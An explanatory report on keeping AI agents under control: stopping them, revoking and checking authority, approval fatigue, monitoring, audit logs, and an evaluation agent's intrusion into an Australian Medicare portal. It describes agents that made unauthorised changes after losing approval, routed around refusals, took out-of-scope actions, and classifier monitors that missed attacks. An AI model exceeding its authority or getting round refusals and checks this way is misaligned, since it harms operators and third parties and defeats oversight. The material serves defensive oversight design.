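According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a stop button should guarantee that once the harness (the program around the model) accepts the stop, it starts no more tools, makes no more requests to the model, withdraws open approval requests and stops any helper agents. Approval requests are easy to overlook. If an engineer stops the shop's agent at 03:12 and a colleague taps "allow" at 03:13 on a restart request still on his phone, the restart goes ahead unless the harness has withdrawn the request.

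Because these failures are in the frameworks themselves, Khan built a gate outside them that refuses any change from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond to each write, but it works only if every change has to pass through it.

### Confirming that an agent has stopped

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an agent's work can continue after it is shut down. In their example, an agent queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process exit. All three steps succeed, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

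Shutting down the worker could be wrong too, because it may also be doing work that someone else authorised. Zhu and Wang therefore withdraw one authorisation at a time:

1. A central record marks the authorisation as withdrawn, and nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each system that can make a protected change installs a fence, a rule that refuses any change relying on the old authorisation.
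3. Each system reports what it accepted before its fence went up, what it still has pending, and which messages it sent or received.
4. A verifier checks that the reports are complete and that every message sent has a recorded outcome. It can then confirm that the authorisation has no remaining way to cause a change.

If the reports show that something is still active, the verifier flags it. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operator waits. The verifier can therefore never confirm that work has stopped at a provider that offers no way to inspect or block pending work, because nobody outside the provider can tell a finished task from a delayed one.

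All 17 test cases produced the expected result. A scheduled change still went through after cancellation alone, and after the authorisation was withdrawn centrally without fences. In the runs with fences, the change was rejected. The tests didn't involve a real provider, so they mainly show that the design is consistent.

A full version would be excessive for the shop's agent, but the shop's gateway could record every job, key and helper agent that the operations agent creates. Closing the alert would start a routine that works through the list and wakes an engineer if it can't account for an item. The list would miss anything the agent created without going through the gateway.

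### Checking authority when a change takes effect

A fence helps because it acts at the last moment before a change becomes permanent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorization. The service that makes the change must find one justification that meets all the relevant conditions:

- A current approval covers this exact change.
- The facts on which the approval depended are still true.
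- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The target, operation and content match what someone approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the agent or the part of the task that the request comes from.

If x is the proposed change together with the current state of the system, and C is the set of available justifications, then:

x is authorised ⇔ there is a J in C such that J is valid for x

A service that checks separately for a live approval and a current version can accept a change it should reject. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, someone approves the change again, and then withdraws the second approval. Both checks could pass, because the first approval is still live and the second one's record identifies the current version, but no live approval covers version 8.

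The check and the change also have to happen as one indivisible step, or someone could withdraw the approval between them. This is straightforward if one database holds both the approval and the data. If they are in separate services, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact change. If someone withdraws the approval after that, the reservation still works until it expires, but it allows only one change, however fast the agent is.

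Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies a similar idea to queues by numbering each version of an agent's authority. For example, an order might enter a queue under version 41 before a cut to the agent's trading limit changes the version to 42. The system that submits orders would then reject this one because its version number is out of date, and the order would need a new authorisation. Shajari tested this only in simulated trading, but the method would suit any job that waits before it runs.

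Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop on their own when they lose authority. Five models worked on tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. In different runs, the agent received no signal, received a notice of the change, or had a tool it could use to check. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service itself didn't check.

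| Model | No signal | Notice | Tool for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Notices worked well for the three stronger models. The tool helped much less because most models seldom used it after the change. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12. Telling an agent that its authority has gone is therefore worthwhile, but the shop shouldn't rely on the agent to ask or to comply. The figures for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs in which its provider refused to answer.

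In a separate test, agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result to production, after someone had silently withdrawn their permission to do so. When the service checked only the state of the code, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to production in all 12 of their runs. With a commit-time check, none did. In 11 of the 12 runs they then published to staging, which the instructions offered as a fallback and for which they had separate permission. On average, Santos-Grueiro's software took less than a millisecond longer than checking the approval directly.

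The approach works only if every change passes through the checking service and the policy lists every fact that matters. It also can't correct a permission that was too broad when it was granted. The token at PocketOS was valid when the deletion took effect, so a check that treated it as a standing permission to delete volumes would have allowed the call.

### Stopping halfway through a change

Stopping an agent faster is not always safer, because it may be partway through a change. Suppose the shop has a second agent for maintenance, which is splitting two million customers' addresses into separate fields for street, town and postcode. It adds the new fields, copies the addresses across in 2,000 batches of 1,000, switches the website to the new fields and removes the old one. If someone revokes its access after batch 800, the website still uses the old field and customers notice nothing.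 If the agent had switched the website before copying, the same revocation would leave 1.2 million customers appearing to have no address.

A database transaction can prevent a half-finished change because the database undoes all of it if the connection fails. However, MySQL commits each change to a table's structure immediately, so it can't undo these changes this way, while PostgreSQL can undo most of them. A transaction covering two million rows could also block other work for a long time. Pausing the agent's process instead of killing it could be worse, because the connection may stay open and keep its locks, leaving customers' orders waiting for an agent that isn't running.

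Dividing the work so that it has safe stopping points, where the live service works whether or not anyone continues, is usually better. In the address example, the end of each batch is a safe stopping point, as long as the website switches last. The record of finished batches should be in the database and updated in the same transaction as each batch, so that another agent or an engineer can continue from there.

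That record also helps if a connection fails just as a batch finishes. Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. This is harmless when the agent is copying an address, but it could issue a refund twice. If each refund has its own identifier and the payment system rejects duplicates, the agent's successor can safely retry.

The shop then needs two ways to stop the agent. An orderly stop refuses new batches but lets the current one finish, and is the right choice when the work is no longer needed. If a batch takes five seconds, this adds at most five seconds to the delay. An immediate stop closes the connection, and the database undoes the current batch. The shop should use it if the agent has started reading data it has no reason to read, even if somebody has to repair the result. The gateway should check with the database whether a batch is in progress,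 because a manipulated agent could keep claiming that it needs a few more seconds. An orderly stop should also become immediate after a fixed time.

Zhu and Wang treat undoing earlier changes as a separate task that needs its own authorisation and doesn't start automatically when access is revoked. An engineer or a tested script with its own identity should do the repair, because it would make little sense to restore access to an agent that has just lost it.

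Revoking access could also leave a change half done. If the agent that restarts the confirmation service had to stop it with one call and start it with another, a revocation between the two would leave the service off until someone woke up and started it. The shop should give the agent a single restart operation, which the cloud provider completes once it has accepted the call.

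## Human approval and monitoring when the agent acts faster than people

A person or a program has to decide whether an agent should stop. A person can decide before the agent acts, while it is working, or afterwards when reading the record.

### Before, during and after

| When the person decides | What the decision can prevent | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The action itself, even an irreversible one | As long as the task can wait |
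| While the agent works | Later actions in the same session | From the first sign of trouble to the damage, minus the time it takes to cut off access |
| Afterwards | A repeat, and further harm from what has already happened | Until nobody can undo the damage |

Prior approval is the only one of these that can stop a single destructive call, but it causes delays. If the shop's agent asks at 03:02 to restart the confirmation service and the engineer wakes up at 03:20, customers go without confirmations for another 18 minutes.

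Live supervision suits work that goes wrong gradually. If an agent edits one order a second and the engineer watching it needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, she has about 30 orders to repair, which is manageable. Watching would not have helped at PocketOS, where the first call did all the damage. People also rarely watch an agent continuously. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four coding sessions open at once and checks in when he needs to. Occasional checks are enough to notice an agent heading in the wrong direction, but not to catch one bad command.

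Reviewing requests afterwards gives people the most time, and works best where the organisation has made deletions reversible. But there may be too many requests to review. A company whose agents make 1,200 requests an hour has 28,800 a day. Checking a random 1% of them at 30 seconds each takes 2.4 hours and has a 99% chance of missing any particular request. Sampling like this finds mistakes that agents make often but misses nearly all the rare ones.

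### The load on approvers

The number of people needed to approve every request is:

reviewers = agents × requests per agent per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

If 200 agents each make six approval requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to review, the work requires 200 × 6 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 10 reviewers working without pause. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take 42 employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for breaks or holidays.

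Even ten reviewers on duty are too few, because requests don't arrive evenly. If a faulty update triggers all 200 agents at once and each needs an approval, the last agent waits ten minutes. If routine requests already take up all the reviewers' time, they never clear the backlog.

Thirty seconds is enough time to review a query that counts orders, but far too little for a 200-line script. Two people can handle the load if they spend five seconds on each request, so the easiest way for reviewers to keep up is to approve requests without reading them.

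In its August post on agent identity, NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of consent fatigue. It compares the problem to MFA bombing, in which an attacker sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can lead its user to approve requests by reflex, even without an attacker. NIST adds that reflexive approvals undermine accountability, which is one of the reasons for requiring human approval.

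### How often people approve, and what they miss

Data from 2026 supports the warning, though much of it comes from a company that sells an alternative. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

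In an experiment described in the same announcement, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per request would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes.

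The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had little consequence for them. An engineer approving changes to her own production database may be more careful. Still, human approval missed most of the clearly dangerous commands under mild conditions, which makes it a poor last safeguard.

Many users stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. Some reports involved both problems. For example,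 a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

Showing people fewer approval prompts may not make them read each one more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules beforehand about what an agent could do alone, what it had to ask about and what it could never do. They saw fewer prompts for actions that exceeded the task than participants using other designs did, but approved a larger share of them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that agents carried out under these rules. The groups aren't fully comparable, because these participants saw prompts only for actions they had already marked as possibly acceptable. Still, 114 of their 140 rules left the decision for later.

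Better approval prompts might help. A useful one for the shop would show which service the agent wants to restart, which alert it is working on and how many unsent confirmations are in memory. It would also show what the agent has already done, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something forbidden. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a folder and later make the folder public. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links earlier actions to their combined consequences instead of listing them by time.

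### Asking less often

An organisation can have a person approve the agent's plan once instead of approving each action. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that they read the plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as a clumsy way of writing the code. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue.

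Approving a plan once works badly when conditions change. Shajari describes a trading agent that its owner has authorised for particular market conditions. A severe disruption can make that authorisation unsuitable even though the agent, its strategy and its credentials have not changed. The owner could then lower the agent's trading limits or require approval again, but only if something detects that the market has changed. Plans also work poorly for investigations. At 03:00 the shop's agent doesn't yet know what is wrong, so any plan it could justify would be vague.

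Requiring approval only for irreversible operations cuts the load much further. If one request in 20 is irreversible, the 200 agents produce 60 approval requests an hour, which take one person half an hour to review. The rule is difficult to apply when the company can reverse a change but not its effects on customers. Suppose an agent sets 5,000 prices to a tenth of their proper value. An engineer can restore the old prices in a minute, but by then customers may have bought hundreds of items, and the company has to honour or cancel those orders.

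A program can also review routine requests and leave the rest to people. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

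In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. People blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the total to just 943. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked, which an organisation would need to know before relying on auto mode for urgent repairs.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a model graded the sessions and people who choose auto mode may do different kinds of work.

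Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found weaknesses when it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would ordinarily do, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

Automatic review works poorly when a request's danger depends on facts the reviewer doesn't have. A classifier might approve restarting the payment service because its input doesn't show that the bank is in the middle of a settlement run. Returning to manual approval also fails at the shop, since nobody is available to approve requests at 03:00. An unattended agent should stop at that point and wake someone.

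Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even though it found that people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The recommendation is compatible with that finding if people pay more attention when they review two important changes a day than when they click through hundreds of prompts. That is plausible, and the higher rejection rate for plans suggests it too, but the experiment didn't test it.

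### Limits that need no approver

Rate limits, caps on sessions and budgets on changes work even when nobody is watching.

| Limit | Example for the shop | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | At most ten calls a minute | A slow leak, since one customer record a minute adds up to 43,200 in 30 days |
| Cap on concurrent sessions | At most ten agents in production at once | A failure that breaks 50 services, leaving 40 agents waiting |
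| Budget on changes | At most 200 changed order records per alert | One harmful change, such as replacing the bank account that receives customers' payments |

A rate limit mainly gives people time to intervene. If an agent is limited to ten calls a minute and an engineer takes three minutes to respond, the agent can make at most 30 more calls in that time. If the engineer never notices the problem, the limit offers little protection, because the agent can continue indefinitely.

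A cap on sessions also limits the work for approvers. If ten agents each make six requests an hour, one reviewer has time to read all 60. The cap has to apply to the organization's agents as a group rather than to each account. Stuck sessions need to expire, or ten idle agents could block another that needs access for important work.

A budget limits the total damage an agent can do, no matter how long it runs unwatched. The budget has to count effects rather than queries, because a single database query can change a million rows. The gateway could run the change inside a transaction, count the affected rows and commit only if the number fits the remaining budget. The shop would also have to decide when the budget refills. If every alert refills it, anyone who can trigger alerts can give the agent more budget.

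A budget also sets a sensible point for requiring human approval. An agent that has used up its 200 changes can ask for more, so the engineer gets one request about an unusually large repair instead of 200 about ordinary ones.

### Why the usual signs of intrusion don't fit

Monitoring software often learns each employee's normal behavior and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Three common measures are working hours, connection locations and typing speed.

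Office hours are irrelevant to an agent that starts whenever something breaks. For the shop's agent, a login at 03:00 is normal, and one at 11:00 may be too.

Checking where an agent logs in from can miss a stolen credential or raise a false alarm. If the agent always runs in the same cloud region, a thief using its credential from another machine in that region looks normal. If the cloud provider moves the agent to a different region, the software may flag the move as suspicious. Two copies of an agent can also log in from Sydney and Frankfurt within an hour of each other, which would trigger another common check, for logins too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time.

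Typing pace can't be used to recognise an agent, because an agent doesn't type. A change in pace could still reveal that a program has started using an employee's account, if commands that used to arrive with pauses and corrections now arrive complete every two seconds. This works only if the employee and their agent don't routinely share the account.

### What to watch instead

An agent's task is a better basis for comparison than a person's habits. The shop knows which alert started each session and what the usual repair involves, so its monitoring could look for:

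- activity in production when no alert is open
- far more records read than the task needs
- a new credential, account or helper agent
- several refusals followed by success through a different route

Coding agents often meet refusals during legitimate work, so an alarm at every refusal would soon cause alarm fatigue. The important thing to monitor is what the agent does next. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, after which it continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. Another approach is sometimes what the user wants, as when the agent finds a way to finish without sensitive data.

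Monitoring built only to find attackers will miss many of the harmless but out-of-scope actions that agents take. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites research in which agents took such actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions. None of the surveyed papers on access control addressed the problem.

Dehghantanha proposes measures that an organisation can calculate from an agent's records. Two of these would be useful for the shop to follow. The out-of-role action rate is how often its agent does something outside its job, and the time-to-contain is how long a problem lasts before somebody stops it.

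Any such baseline goes out of date when the agent changes. A new model, prompt or tool can alter what the agent does even if its identity and permissions stay the same, and Shajari argues that its previous authority shouldn't automatically carry over. The shop could set tighter limits on each new version for its first few weeks.

An alarm that only sends a message is also too slow for many agents. The monitoring system can pause the session first and let an engineer decide whether to resume it. But a mistaken pause could leave the order confirmations stuck until morning. The shop might therefore pause the session automatically when the agent creates a credential, which it should never do, but only send a message when the agent reads more records than usual.

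### Telling the agent's act from its user's

Suppose the orders database records that Alice's account cancelled order 4127 at 14:02. Alice may have cancelled it herself, she may have asked her agent to do it, or the agent may have decided to do it while working on something else. If the agent uses her login, the record is identical in all three cases and cannot be used to tell them apart later.

So the agent needs its own credential, and a usable record needs several pieces of information:

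| What to record | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The agent's identity, and separately the person or team it acts for | Whether a person or a program sent the request |
| The typed instruction, schedule or alert that started the session | Whether anyone asked for the work |
| The exact operation and its arguments | What the agent tried to do |
| The versions of the model, instructions and policy | Whether the same request would have the same result today |
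| Who approved it, what the screen showed and for how long | Whether a person really made the decision |
| The outcome, with an identifier shared by every system involved | What happened, and which entries belong together |

One instruction may produce log entries at the gateway, the tool server and the database, and the shared identifier links them. Without it, an investigator has to match the entries by time, which is unreliable when ten agents are each making two calls a second.

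Recording how long an approval prompt was on screen is useful because a log entry such as "approved by Alice" can be misleading. If Alice clicked after half a second, the entry shows that she had the chance to object, but it is poor evidence that she agreed. Without the display time, people reading the log could hold her responsible for a decision she never really made.

An agent that controls a user's web browser is harder to identify, because the website may receive only the user's normal login. In that case, the program running the agent has to keep a record of the agent's actions somewhere the agent can't edit. Only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey is mainly about recording and auditing what agents have done, so there is little research to draw on so far.

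A complete record is also too long to read. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that tools should pick out important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent used. If a gateway has recorded the session, a reviewer can replay the relevant part.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI evaluation gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research public spending on medicine. It wasn't a deployed agent, and according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often deployed agents do such things, but it is better evidence about detection, because two organisations had a chance to notice the access.

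Documents that the government released on 23 November give this timeline, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5am | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
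| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September, 6pm | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The access took place on 18 June in the United States, the date given in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and much of the other coverage.

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. In its email to the agency, OpenAI also said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

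OpenAI had records of what its agent did, but it found the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of runs, which it began after the Hugging Face breach. In October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

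Services Australia seems not to have noticed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, but the published timeline doesn't show whether it was monitoring this old portal in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

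Before turning to the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Albanese said that systems had repeatedly told the agent "no". These refusals were a possible warning sign, and monitoring that looked for refusals followed by success elsewhere might have caught it. This is easier to see in hindsight, because an agent doing research on the web routinely meets closed pages, and few of those lead to an intrusion.

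After detection, OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then sent the message to a public inbox for security tips, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. The shop could easily avoid the inbox delay by keeping a list of whom to phone at each supplier whose systems its agents can reach.

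Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports Kwon's testimony that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but it is only one case, described by the company itself.

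The government announced the results of a rapid review on 10 November and accepted all 18 recommendations. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so the public still has no official explanation of why the portal's owner missed the intrusion. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is less firm than headlines about compulsory reporting suggest. Another is to make it an offence for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to BBC reporting relayed by Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

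A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, and a company that monitors its agents poorly would discover few incidents to report. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, which would at least give them a reason to disclose what they find.
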